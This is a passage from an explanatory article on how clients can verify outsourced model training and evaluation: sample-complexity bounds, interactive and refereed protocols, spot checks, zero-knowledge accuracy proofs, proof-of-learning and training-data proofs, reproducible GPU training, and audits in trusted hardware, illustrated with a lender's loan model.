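The provider doesn't know which letters the lender has labelled. If it mislabels 2% of the letters, the chance that it gets all 150 right is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The number of known letters depends on ε and δ but not on *d*, so the lender saves more labelling when the class is richer.

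A provider that mislabels only a few letters probably won't be caught, so the training has to tolerate some false labels. If 2% of the labels are false, each model's measured error differs by at most 2 percentage points from what it would be with correct labels. The model with the lowest measured error is then at most 4 percentage points worse on those letters than the one the lender would have found with correct labels.

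This result doesn't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's bound, which covers all distributions, including those with random labels. Query delegation excludes such distributions by assumption. It also saves only labels, because the lender still does the training. A client that lacks hardware would have to combine it with a proof that someone else ran the training correctly.

### When learning needs chosen questions

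Sometimes random examples aren't enough for learning in practice, and the learner has to ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for one class of functions, a client with only random examples can still check the result. Each function in the class takes *n* yes-or-no answers and equals a weighted sum of a few parities. A parity records whether the number of "yes" answers to a chosen set of questions is odd or even. Small decision trees belong to this class.

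If the client knows which parities matter, it can estimate their weights from random examples. But with 50 questions there are 2⁵⁰ parities, about a quadrillion, which is too many to try. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the important ones efficiently, but it needs labels for inputs it selects. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find them from random examples alone.

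In the protocol, the client runs the Goldreich-Levin algorithm and sends its questions to the provider. The client arranges the questions in *n* batches and picks one batch at random in which to hide inputs whose labels it already knows. The provider can't tell which batch this is, so it risks exposure if it lies often in any batch. After enough repetitions, a provider that keeps lying is almost certain to be caught. Any unimportant parities on the client's list do little harm, since their estimated weights are close to zero.

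*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) reduces the client's work further. The number of random examples the client needs depends on how many parities the client wants to find and how precisely, but not on *n*. In another of the paper's protocols, for functions that depend on only *k* of the *n* inputs, the client needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples, however large *n* is. A third protocol covers certain logic circuits of fixed depth, but it guarantees only that the error is within a factor of the best, and that factor grows slowly with *n*.

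### Comparing the model with an agreed method

Many training methods work well without any proof that they find a near-best model. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a second kind of verification, in which the client accepts a model if its error is at most ε above the average error of a named algorithm. They use the average because the algorithm's results vary from run to run, and a client with too few examples to run it can't know how a particular run would have gone.

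The lender then asks whether the model is as good as those the agreed method normally produces, instead of whether any model in the class could do better. A contract could reasonably set this standard, since the provider controls how carefully it applies the method but not how good the best model in the class is.

Ngo and Kim developed a similar idea into certificates that anyone can check. The protocols with several rounds of messages require the provider to take part each time a client checks a model. With a publicly verifiable certificate of statistical validity, the provider publishes one file, which any number of clients can then check on their own data.

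The method covers algorithms that use data only through averages. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, is one example, because at each step it asks in which direction the average loss falls fastest. Each question may depend on the earlier answers. In the simplest case, the algorithm makes no random choices and gives a valid result whenever every answer is within τ of the true average. The procedure is then:

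1. The provider runs the algorithm on its own data, answers each of its *k* questions to within τ/3, and publishes the model and the list of answers.
2. A client runs the same algorithm but feeds it the published answers. This reproduces all *k* questions. If the run doesn't end with the published model, the client rejects.
3. The client measures all *k* averages on its own examples, each to within τ/3. It accepts if every measured average is within 2τ/3 of the published answer.

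If the client accepts, every published answer is within τ of the true average in the client's own population. The algorithm could then have produced the published model on that population, even if the provider's data came from somewhere else. Lenders in several countries could each check the same certificate against their own loans.

### Why the number of examples grows so slowly

The provider answers the questions one after another, and each answer affects the next question. As with a reused held-out set, protecting *k* such answers takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √k. The client faces the same questions, but the published answers determine all of them before the client's examples come into play. It can therefore use the ordinary correction for *k* averages fixed in advance. To measure all of them to within *t* with failure probability δ, Hoeffding's inequality requires

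n = ln(2k/δ) / (2t²)

examples. For a margin of 3 points and 95% confidence, 1,000 questions take about 5,900 examples and a million questions take about 9,700. Growth with √k would have multiplied the number by 32. As in any acceptance test, the provider must not know the client's examples when it makes the certificate.

Ngo and Kim's guarantee that a client will accept an honest certificate holds only if the client's population is the same as the provider's. A rejection therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, since the lender's applicants may simply differ from the provider's. An acceptance shows that the model is near-best in some class for the client if the algorithm provably finds a near-best model in that class. If the algorithm often gets stuck at mediocre models, the accepted model may be one of them.

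The certificate also reduces only the data a client needs, not the computation, because each client repeats the algorithm's steps. Ngo and Kim show that this computation is hard to avoid for the full guarantee. The client needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples by Mutreja and Shafer's bound, while a certificate with *k* questions needs only about log(k)/τ². If ε and τ are similar, log(k) must therefore be at least on the order of √d. For a class with d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is around 2¹⁰⁰ questions, more than any computer could process.

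Algorithms that make random choices add another difficulty, since a dishonest provider could pick the choices that favour it. Ngo and Kim have the provider derive those choices from a hash of what it has produced so far. The provider can still try many variants until the hash gives a favourable result, and the protection weakens exponentially with the number of rounds of fresh random choices. The method therefore suits algorithms that choose a random starting point and then follow fixed rules, but not those that make new random choices at every step. The security proof treats the hash function as perfectly random and assumes that the provider's computing power is limited.

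### How far this is from neural networks in use

None of these papers gives a practical protocol for the neural networks that companies train today. They cover much simpler classes of models, and several of the protocols assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. That assumption is false for real loan applications, because a high income and a large deposit tend to occur together.

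The lower bound is also high for large networks. For common kinds of network, the VC dimension d is at least roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With 70 billion parameters, √d is about 265,000, so for a tolerance of 5 points the lower bound is about 100 million labelled examples, ignoring constants. This figure is for the hardest possible distribution. Networks learn from real data with far fewer examples than the worst-case theory requires, so checking them might also take fewer, but nobody can rely on that without a protocol that proves it.

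Ngo and Kim's certificates look closer to practice because they apply to gradient descent, but a network with a billion parameters needs a billion averages at each training step. Over 100,000 steps, that makes 10¹⁴ averages, or 100 terabytes at one byte each. By the formula above, about 20,000 examples would be enough for a client to check them all to within 3 points. But many of the averages would be far smaller than 3 points, so the check would hardly constrain them, and a finer margin would take many more examples.

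Another obstacle is that completeness requires the honest provider to find a model within ε of the best in the class, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for large networks. Gur and colleagues show that if the honest provider had unlimited computing power and every input had a fixed correct label, a client could verify any class with a constant number of labelled examples. A real provider can't tell how far its network is from the best one, so it can't prove to the client that the gap is at most ε.

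## Can a client confirm a score with fewer evaluations of its own?

Once a loan has ended, the lender's records contain its outcome, so a computer alone can score a default-prediction model. Other tasks need a person to judge every output. Suppose the lender also orders a model that drafts replies to customers' complaints. Letters arrive every day and cost nothing to collect, but a compliance officer needs 15 minutes to decide whether a reply is acceptable, so a test on 2,000 letters takes 500 hours. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a case where testing is more demanding, a model that predicts how proteins interact. To test one prediction, researchers often have to synthesise and purify the proteins and then image them with an electron microscope.

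Couteau and colleagues therefore count the work of drawing an input separately from the work of running the model on it and judging the output. If judging takes the most work, the provider can do most of it and the client can check a small share. This helps with the complaint letters but not with the loans, because both sides have to wait to see whether a new borrower repays.

### Rechecking part of the provider's results

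The protocols of Couteau and colleagues are interactive proofs of proximity. In such a proof, the prover convinces the verifier that a claim is close to the truth, and the verifier examines only a small part of the evidence. The simplest one is a spot check. For the lender it would run as follows:

1. The provider commits to its model and claims that a certain share of its replies is unacceptable.
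2. The lender draws *m* letters at random and sends them all to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model on every letter, judges every reply and returns *m* verdicts.
4. The lender rejects if the share of "unacceptable" verdicts is too far from the claim.
5. Otherwise the lender picks *q* of the letters at random, runs the committed model on them and judges those replies itself. It rejects if any of its verdicts differs from the provider's.

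Let *g* be the difference between the largest deviation from the claimed score that the client will tolerate and the smallest deviation it wants to catch. Ignoring constant factors, the client needs to draw 1/g² inputs but needs only 1/g rechecks. For g = 0.02, that means 2,500 inputs and 50 rechecks.

A few rechecks are enough because each false verdict changes the total by only one, so the provider must falsify at least *d* × *m* verdicts to make the share of unacceptable replies look lower by *d*. As in query delegation, about 3/*d* random checks are enough to find at least one of them with 95% probability. The lender needs to find only one false verdict, which takes far fewer judgements than measuring the share from scratch.

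Suppose the provider claims 9% and the lender wants to catch a true share of 11%. The lender draws 5,000 letters, accepts at most 483 "unacceptable" verdicts and rechecks 250 of the provider's verdicts. An honest provider whose model meets the claim fails about 5% of the time. A model with a true share of 11% produces about 550 unacceptable replies, so a dishonest provider typically has to falsify 67 verdicts, and it succeeds about 6% of the time. The lender judges 250 replies, one eighth of the number it would need for similar risks without the provider's help. The general formula of Couteau and colleagues covers every possible claim and uses looser inequalities, so for the same gap and 95% confidence it requires about 88,000 letters, and a spot check with the same margins needs about 740 rechecks.

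The provider has to judge all 5,000 replies, so the two sides together do more work than the lender would have done alone. Couteau and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the model's owner benefits from a favourable audit and usually has more resources than the auditor. The lender must keep its choice of rechecks secret until it has all the verdicts, or the provider could falsify only those that won't be rechecked. The provider has seen every letter by the end of the audit, so the lender needs new ones to test a later model.

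The same method works for other measures that can be calculated from shares of cases. For example, to compare the approval rates of two groups of loan applicants, an auditor needs four shares: each group's share of all applicants and its share of applicants who are approved. If one group is small, the auditor has to know these shares more precisely, which takes more evaluations.

### Why the numbers cannot fall further

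Couteau and colleagues prove that a client needs at least on the order of 1/g rechecks, because with far fewer, a provider could falsify a share *g* of the verdicts and probably go undetected. The client and provider together need on the order of 1/g² judgements. If fewer were enough, the client could play both roles itself and measure the share with fewer judgements than is statistically possible. With so few evaluations, no protocol can guarantee that an honest provider always passes, because a random sample may be unrepresentative.

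The number of fresh inputs can't shrink either, however many messages the two sides exchange. A model might write unacceptable replies to 9% of letters from one population of customers and 11% of letters from another. A dishonest provider facing the second population can act exactly as an honest provider would with the first, inventing any data it needs. The lender's only evidence about which population it faces is therefore its own letters, and distinguishing 9% from 11% takes on the order of 1/g² of them.

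The argument doesn't hold when the claimed share is close to zero. If the provider claims that its model never writes an unacceptable reply and the lender wants to detect a true share of 2%, the 3/n rule for a perfect score applies, so the lender can judge 150 replies itself and reject if any is unacceptable.

### Generated inputs and agreed randomness

The client can avoid drawing the full sample if a program generates the inputs. The program always produces the same letter from the same seed, a string of random bits, so both sides can recreate any letter. The provider works through the whole list of seeds, while the client generates only the letters it wants to recheck, so it needs on the order of 1/g inputs as well as 1/g judgements.

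Neither side should be able to choose seeds that favor it. Couteau and colleagues suggest that the parties first fix the model, the generator and the rules for judging, and then derive the seeds from a public value nobody can control, such as the result of a future lottery. The provider evaluates its model once on the resulting list, and any number of auditors can check its claims with their own secret rechecks. The same list can also be used for several criteria, and under their formula, going from one criterion to 20 less than doubles its length.

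With generated inputs, the provider's list of verdicts would be the longest message, so Couteau and colleagues replace it with a series of totals. The provider states the total for the whole list, and the client secretly picks one entry. The provider then splits the list into halves and states a total for each, after which the client reveals which half contains its entry. They repeat this with the chosen half until one entry is left, which takes 13 rounds for a list of 5,000, and the client judges that entry itself. If a total is false, the total for at least one of its halves must also be false, so splitting the list never removes the error. The client repeats the procedure with different entries until it would almost certainly have caught a false total.

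However, the result applies only to generated letters. Let τ be the largest difference between any event's probability under the real distribution and under the generated one. The share of unacceptable replies to real letters can differ by up to τ from the share the audit confirmed. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated letters, the difference can reach 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 1%, the overall share can be off by up to one percentage point, but the share for a group that makes up 5% of the generated letters can be off by up to 50 points. The protocol doesn't measure τ, and establishing it may take many real letters, which would remove much of the saving.

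### When the two sides judge differently

A provider fails the spot check if a single verdict differs, but two careful compliance officers won't always agree about a reply. If the lender's and the provider's officers disagree on 2% of replies, an honest provider has less than a 1% chance of passing 250 rechecks. If the lender tolerates some differences, a dishonest provider can hide false verdicts among them.

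Couteau and colleagues find the point at which this becomes a problem. They assume that the two sides' scores may differ by any amount on a share ρ of the inputs and by at most γ on the rest, with scores between 0 and 1. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

For yes-or-no verdicts γ is zero, so κ is simply the share of replies on which the two sides may disagree.

An honest provider's verdicts differ from the client's at a rate of up to κ. If the provider's claim is wrong by *g*, the client's own average may be κ closer to the false claim than the provider's true average is, so the verdicts needed to support the claim differ from the client's at a rate of at least *g* − κ. The client can distinguish a false claim from an honest one only if this rate is larger than κ, which means that *g* must be more than 2κ. The client then needs on the order of 1/η² inputs and *g*/η²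 rechecks, where η = *g* − 2κ.

For g = 0.02 and yes-or-no verdicts, constants aside, this gives:

| Share of replies on which the sides may disagree | Inputs | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,500 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.9% | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% or more | no guarantee | no guarantee |

This is a severe limit for tasks that depend on human judgement. If officers disagree on 5% of replies, the protocol can detect a false claim only if it is off by more than 10 percentage points. Clearer written instructions for the officers would therefore help more than extra rechecks.

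If the two sides' graded scores are always close but rarely identical, the client can ignore differences of up to γ and count only larger ones. In one example from Couteau and colleagues, where scores differ by up to 0.1 and the remaining gap is 0.01, this reduces the number of rechecks by a factor of about 20.

The protocol also assumes the limit on disagreement, κ, without checking it. A lender could estimate κ by having both sides judge the same replies beforehand, but a dishonest provider could disagree on purpose in that trial so that more disagreement is allowed later. The result concerns the share of replies that the provider's officers judge unacceptable. The share could be up to κ higher by the lender's own standard.

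### Two providers who check each other

A client with two competing providers can get by with even less work of its own. Canetti and colleagues study a client that must choose the better of two models with the help of two provers, at least one of whom is honest. They call this refereed learning, after earlier protocols in which competing servers check each other's computations.

In the protein example, two companies might each promote their own model. The client draws a random list of protein pairs and asks both companies to test experimentally how each pair interacts. When the companies report the same result, the client accepts it, because one of them is honest. The first time they differ, the client runs that experiment itself. This shows which company reported falsely, and the client relies on the other company's results from then on. Finally, the client picks the model that made fewer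 mistakes on the list.

The client runs at most one experiment, however long the list is. Finding a model whose error is within η of the better one's takes a list of on the order of 1/η² pairs. With a single provider, the client would need on the order of 1/η results of its own as a check, or about 50 for η = 2 percentage points, ignoring constants. The companies still have to run thousands of experiments. A variant reduces their work by testing only the pairs on which the two models disagree, since the other pairs affect both scores equally, but the chosen model's error may then exceed the better one's by η plus a small percentage of the better one's error.

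The one-experiment protocol rests on three assumptions:

- **At least one company is honest.** If both report the same false result, the client never checks it. Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work when both sides act strategically but want opposite outcomes, though their proof doesn't cover this. Two companies that share a parent firm, or a faulty laboratory, would not be suitable.
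- **Each question has one fixed answer.** If an experiment can give different results on different days, the client's single experiment may discredit the honest company. The same problem rules out the complaint letters, where two honest officers can disagree.
- **The client can test any case it chooses.** Canetti and colleagues prove that a client that can only collect random cases with their correct answers needs on the order of 1/η of them, even with two provers.

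Comparing two models that are both almost perfect is harder. If one is wrong once in a million cases and the other twice, the client would need an enormous random list of cases to see the difference. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol that finds a model whose error is at most, for example, 10% larger than the better one's, however small both errors are. It draws cases at random from those on which the two models disagree. To prevent a dishonest company from tampering with this selection, one company states a total over all possible inputs and over each half of them, and the other points out a half whose total is false. They repeat this within that half until one input is left, which the client checks. With inputs of 50 yes-or-no answers, this takes 50 rounds.

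The client's work remains small, but the companies may have to run both models on all 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about a quadrillion. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this exponential growth in the companies' work, even if everyone can read the models' code, provided that certain well-known problems in computer science are as hard as most researchers believe. The companies can work efficiently in special cases, such as models that depend on only a few of the input features.

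### Proving a score without revealing the model

Sometimes the client has the correct answers but can't run the model, because the provider wants to keep the parameters secret. The provider can then give a zero-knowledge proof of accuracy. As Peng and colleagues describe it, both sides know the test records with their correct answers, the hash of the model's parameters and the required score, but only the provider knows the parameters. The provider proves that it knows parameters that match the hash, and that the model with these parameters reaches the required score on the test records.

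Such a proof saves the client no judging, since someone must have found the correct answers beforehand. Its cost falls mostly on the provider. Peng and colleagues collected the figures that developers had reported by August 2025, among them these:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDT | Decision tree with 1,029 nodes, tested on 5,000 records | 250 seconds | 15.6 seconds | 287 kilobytes |
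| ZEN | Small neural networks for images | 147 to 4,710 seconds | under 0.5 seconds | 192 bytes |
| Artemis | GPT-2, an early language model | 200 to 240 minutes | 0.014 seconds | 15 kilobytes |

The developers used different hardware, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The first row is encouraging for the lender, because a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of simple questions, is a realistic model for loan applications. The designers of that proof method saved work by proving each part of the tree once for all 5,000 records together. Proofs for neural networks take much more computation. Artemis needed a machine with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory for GPT-2, which has about 117 million parameters. Peng and colleagues also list zkLLM, which takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single prediction of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that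 rate, proofs for a 2,000-question test could take 500 hours.

The client can reduce the proving time by demanding proofs for only a random sample of the answers, as with a model in service. To raise the score by one percentage point, the provider would have to replace at least 20 of the 2,000 answers with ones the committed model didn't produce. Proofs for 300 answers would have at least a 95% chance of exposing a replacement and would take at most 75 hours.

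A valid proof establishes the score on one particular file, but not how that file was created or chosen. The records may come from the wrong population, or their labels may be wrong. If the provider supplied the file, it could have trained the model on it or picked the easiest of many files, and the proof would still be valid. Couteau and colleagues similarly criticize proofs that cover only the computation, because a provider can still influence the result through the training data, the test data, the choice of measure and the settings.

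The client can prevent much of this by supplying the test records itself after the provider has committed to the model. The client should also check that the committed model is the one it will use. ZEN, for example, rounds a network's numbers so that proofs take less computation. The proven score therefore belongs to the rounded network, and the original may score slightly differently.

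## Can a client check training by repeating parts of it?

An acceptance test can't show whether the provider trained the model as agreed. Suppose the lender's contract requires the provider to train only on the lender's 18,000 records and to go through them ten times. The lender could check whether the provider complied by repeating the whole run, but that would defeat the purpose of outsourcing it. Instead, the lender can ask for a detailed record of the run and repeat small parts of the training.

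### What a training transcript contains

In each training step, the program moves the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. With batches of 90, going through the lender's records ten times takes 2,000 steps. A training transcript contains what another party needs to repeat any of them:

- the training data, with a commitment to them
- the order in which the program used the examples
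- the random seed
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move in each step
- checkpoints saved at regular intervals

A client can't reliably repeat part of the training from a checkpoint that contains only the parameters. Common training methods base each step partly on running averages from earlier steps, and they change the learning rate during training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore also saves those averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest repetition may produce different parameters.

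### Repeating a segment

If the provider saves a checkpoint after every tenth step, the 2,000 steps form 200 segments. The lender can then check the run as follows:

1. The provider finishes training and commits to the whole transcript, including every checkpoint and the final model.
2. The lender picks some segments at random.
3. For each one, the provider discloses the checkpoints at its start and end and the batches used in between. The lender checks them against the commitment.
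4. The lender loads the first checkpoint, runs the ten steps itself and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

The provider must commit before it learns which parts the lender will check, just as it must when a client rechecks verdicts. *OVIG* (2026), a similar protocol in which a committee of auditors repeats parts of the training, has the same rule.

Each segment starts from the checkpoint at which the previous one ended. If all 200 segments are correct, the agreed program therefore produced the final model from the agreed starting point and the committed data, though those data may still be unsuitable. If *k* of *N* segments are false and the lender repeats *s* of them, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is

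1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

For the lender, repeating ten of the 200 segments takes 5% of the original training work and gives these chances:

| False segments | Share of the run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 66.0% |
| 40 | 20% | 89.9% |

According to Xia and colleagues, a lender checking a run of 200 steps would have to repeat 51 segments to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false ones. That is about a quarter of the training. The share is smaller on longer runs, because if 5% of the segments are false, about 59 checks are enough however many segments there are.

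Ten checks would almost certainly catch a provider that skipped half the training and invented the missing checkpoints. They would probably miss a provider that changed the model in a single segment and trained honestly in the rest. The later segments correctly continue training from the altered model, so only a check of that segment would reveal the change.

Even a 22.8% chance of detection can deter a provider that only wants to save money. If the contract sets the penalty at more than 4.4 times the saving, the expected penalty is larger than the saving.

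Xia and colleagues try to improve these odds by choosing segments less evenly. The provider reports the loss at each step and how far the parameters moved. The auditor uses some of its checks on steps where these numbers look unusual and the rest on steps chosen at random. Because the provider could have invented the numbers, the auditor uses them only to choose steps, and decides whether a step passes by repeating it.

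In runs with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. On a smaller model, for two kinds of altered learning rate, audits with a 90% chance of selecting a false step took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling with the same chance. For skipped steps, one audit took 38% longer. The researchers knew which steps were false when they set the number of checks. A client wouldn't, so it can't count on the same time savings.

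### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of a training record that serves as evidence of the work done to train a model. The record was meant to let the owner of a stolen model show that it had trained the model, and to let a developer that spreads training over many untrusted computers check what each one returns.

In one scheme, the prover logs the batches and intermediate checkpoints that lead from the starting parameters to the final ones. The verifier repeats some segments of the training, prioritizing those where the parameters changed most, because honest training usually changes them in small steps. Developers have to save more information but don't have to change the model or the training method.

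The security argument relies on training being easier to run forwards than backwards. A thief has the final parameters but not the training steps that produced them, and the seeds and other random choices that shaped those steps are secret. Jia and colleagues argue that reconstructing the steps backwards from the final parameters takes at least as much work as training.

The verifier can't demand an exact match, because honest repetitions on different hardware give slightly different parameters. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe the usual comparison. Let A be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, B the reported checkpoint at its end and B′ the result of the repetition. The segment passes if

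distance(B, B′) ÷ ½ · [distance(A, B) + distance(A, B′)] < ε,

so the two results must lie close together compared with how far the parameters moved during the segment. With a small ε, the verifier may reject honest providers, and with a large one it may accept false checkpoints.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found provers could forge some of these records with little compute. Proof-of-learning is therefore not sound in the strict sense. A record that passes is evidence against the kinds of forgery the verifier's tests can detect, but nobody has proved that other kinds are impossible or require a lot of compute.

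Proof-of-learning also targets a different adversary from the one a client may face. It is meant to stop someone who wants to use less computation than the training would require. A provider that wants to hide forbidden data or a backdoor might be willing to use more.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, in which the provider has to convince the verifier that a model came from one particular dataset. The verifier should accept a true transcript with high probability and reject one that names a different dataset, as long as the provider has only realistic computing power. The researchers can't prove that their protocol achieves this, so they tested it against a range of attacks, including all those published against proof-of-learning.

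The protocol keeps the provider from freely choosing the starting parameters and the order of the data, because a random seed determines both. To get the seed, the provider hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number it chooses, and hashes the result. If the provider later changes one digit in one loan record, the seed and the data order change too, and the reported checkpoints no longer fit the order that the altered dataset requires.

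To test that fit without repeating the training, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily overfits to the examples it has just seen. They measure memorisation of an example *d* at a checkpoint *W* as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

In an honest run, the average memorisation of a segment's examples peaks at the checkpoint directly after that segment, then gradually declines. If the provider invented a checkpoint, the peak is missing.

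The researchers can also estimate how much of the data a provider skipped. They measure how much the memorisation of each example rose during a segment, and find the level that, for instance, 10% of unseen examples fall below. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If 4% of the examples the provider claims to have used in the segment fall below it, the provider can have skipped at most about 40% of them. The estimate is only an upper limit, so the verifier treats a high value as a reason to repeat the segment.

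In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Repeating one of the 18 segments between checkpoints takes 5.6% of the original computation. Running the new tests on 1% of the examples in every segment takes about 1.3%. The skipping test consistently distinguished honest segments from those in which the researchers had left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data.

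Added data are harder to find, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of examples it has never seen. The memorisation test didn't detect the addition even when the researchers added 50% more data to a segment. But the parameters moved conspicuously far during that segment. They also did so when the added data were only 5% but of a different kind, computer code instead of web text. The verifier can then repeat the training for the suspicious segment.

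These tests don't detect small additions to the training data or small direct changes to the parameters, and either could be enough to insert a backdoor. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model's own behaviour generates the training data, because the provider can't commit to data that don't exist yet. The experiments covered only language models, so the lender couldn't assume that the memorisation tests work on its loan classifier. It could still use the seed rule and repeat segments of the training.

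### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU split the sums differently and therefore round differently. Srivastava and colleagues got identical models when they repeated training on the same type of GPU, but different types produced models that drifted further apart as training continued. An auditor with a different type of GPU would find that no checkpoint's hash matched, even if the provider was honest.

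Their remedy starts by computing with more digits than the final model needs and rounding after each intermediate calculation, such as a layer of the network. This removes most differences, because they first appear in the extra digits. Rounding fails when a value is close to the midpoint between two rounded values. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So the provider records whether it rounded up or down whenever a value is close to a midpoint, and the auditor rounds the same way.

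With this method, Srivastava and colleagues repeated entire training runs exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for the image classifier ResNet-50 and for GPT-2. The time per step and the size of the rounding record were:

| Model | Ordinary training | Provider | Auditor | Rounding record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 seconds | 28 seconds | 31 seconds | 91–96 MB |
| GPT-2 | 8 seconds | 11 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 18–20 MB |

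The record is large but much smaller than full checkpoints. Proof-of-learning would need 2.78 gigabytes per step for GPT-2 if the prover saved the parameters at every step. The auditor needed the record to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so it may be possible to shrink the record further.

A dishonest provider could falsify rounding decisions to influence the model, but it would have little room to do so. Differences between GPUs moved the final parameters by an average distance of 1.1, compared with 133 when the researchers changed the order of the training data. A client that would accept any random data order should have little reason to worry about rounding, although Srivastava and colleagues do not establish exactly what a provider could achieve by falsifying it.

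If training can be repeated exactly, a verifier needs no tolerance and can treat any difference as an error. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor repeats the whole run. The client would call in an auditor only if it suspected a problem, but would then have to find one with enough hardware. A provider that fine-tunes a secret base model would also have to show that model to the auditor.

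### Two providers and a referee

The client can also pay two providers to run the same training and compare their final models. If the models are identical, the client accepts them. If they differ, someone has to find out which provider made the mistake, which takes surprisingly little computation. This method is called refereed delegation, and refereed learning is modelled on it. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted it to neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, which is building a network of untrusted machines for training.

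The referee can be the client itself. Both providers start from the same parameters and end with different ones, so there must be a first step at which they diverged. For the lender's 2,000 steps, the search could go as follows:

1. Each provider sends the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps.
2. Both providers repeat those 100 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to five steps.
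3. They repeat the five steps and send a hash for each, which leaves one step.
4. Each provider lists the operations within that step in a fixed order, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
5. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to the checkpoint or operation it came from. If they disagree only about the output, it recomputes that one operation.

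The repeated steps total 105, about 5% of the run for each provider. Saving more checkpoints reduces the repetition but takes more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes, while 100 take a few terabytes and reduce the repetition to about 1%. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

As in refereed learning, the guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. If both are dishonest and return different false models, the referee exposes one provider and accepts the other's model. Even if both are honest, a single fault may affect them both if they rent machines in the same data centre.

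The method also depends on honest providers getting exactly the same result. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. This removes the need for a rounding record, but the GPU can do less work in parallel. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 126% longer on a larger A100, so having two providers do it takes about 4.5 times the computation of a single ordinary run. The researchers estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they cover.

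RepOps works only if each provider trains on a single GPU. Large models need many GPUs at once, and the researchers leave multi-GPU training to future work. RepOps also doesn't yet support the lower-precision numbers that developers often use to save memory. The client must also give both providers the same starting model and a complete training program, which it can't do if a company keeps the base model's parameters secret.

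### Spot checks in protected hardware

A company that sells fine-tuning of a secret model won't give the client the checkpoints needed to repeat parts of the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for this case. It repeats parts of the training on the provider's premises in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running there, so the client can confirm that it is the agreed checking program.

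Training the whole model inside a protected processor is impractical. For a small image model, doing so raised the training time from 6.8 to 210.7 seconds, and large language models didn't fit into the 16 gigabytes of protected memory available to the researchers. AFTUNE therefore lets the provider train on ordinary GPUs and uses the protected processor only for checks afterwards.

A neural network processes data through a series of layers. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, for example four layers over eight steps. During training, the provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client. Later the client picks blocks at random. For each one, the protected processor checks the saved values against the hashes, recomputes the block and sends the client only a pass or fail result.

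The provider computes these hashes itself, so a single block proves little on its own. But each block's outputs must be the next block's inputs, and the chain begins with the client's own data and the base model, whose hash the provider must publish before any contract exists.

Jin and colleagues measured the costs of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples with blocks of that size:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
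|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.8 seconds | 114.9 seconds |
| Training with AFTUNE | 76.1 seconds | 134.9 seconds |
| Saved data | 146 GB | 206 GB |
| Preparing a block for a check | up to 15 seconds | up to 28 seconds |
| Checking a block | 48 seconds | 78 seconds |

The provider's training slows by about a fifth, but it also needs a lot of storage. If storage grows in proportion to the number of examples, one pass through 18,000 examples of similar length would need about 1.3 terabytes for the smaller model. The smaller model's training run lasted 76 seconds, but checking its 128 or more blocks one after another would take more than an hour and a half. Several protected processors can share the work, but most clients would check a sample of the blocks.

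For the same model and block size, Jin and colleagues calculated how often random checks would catch different kinds of cheating:

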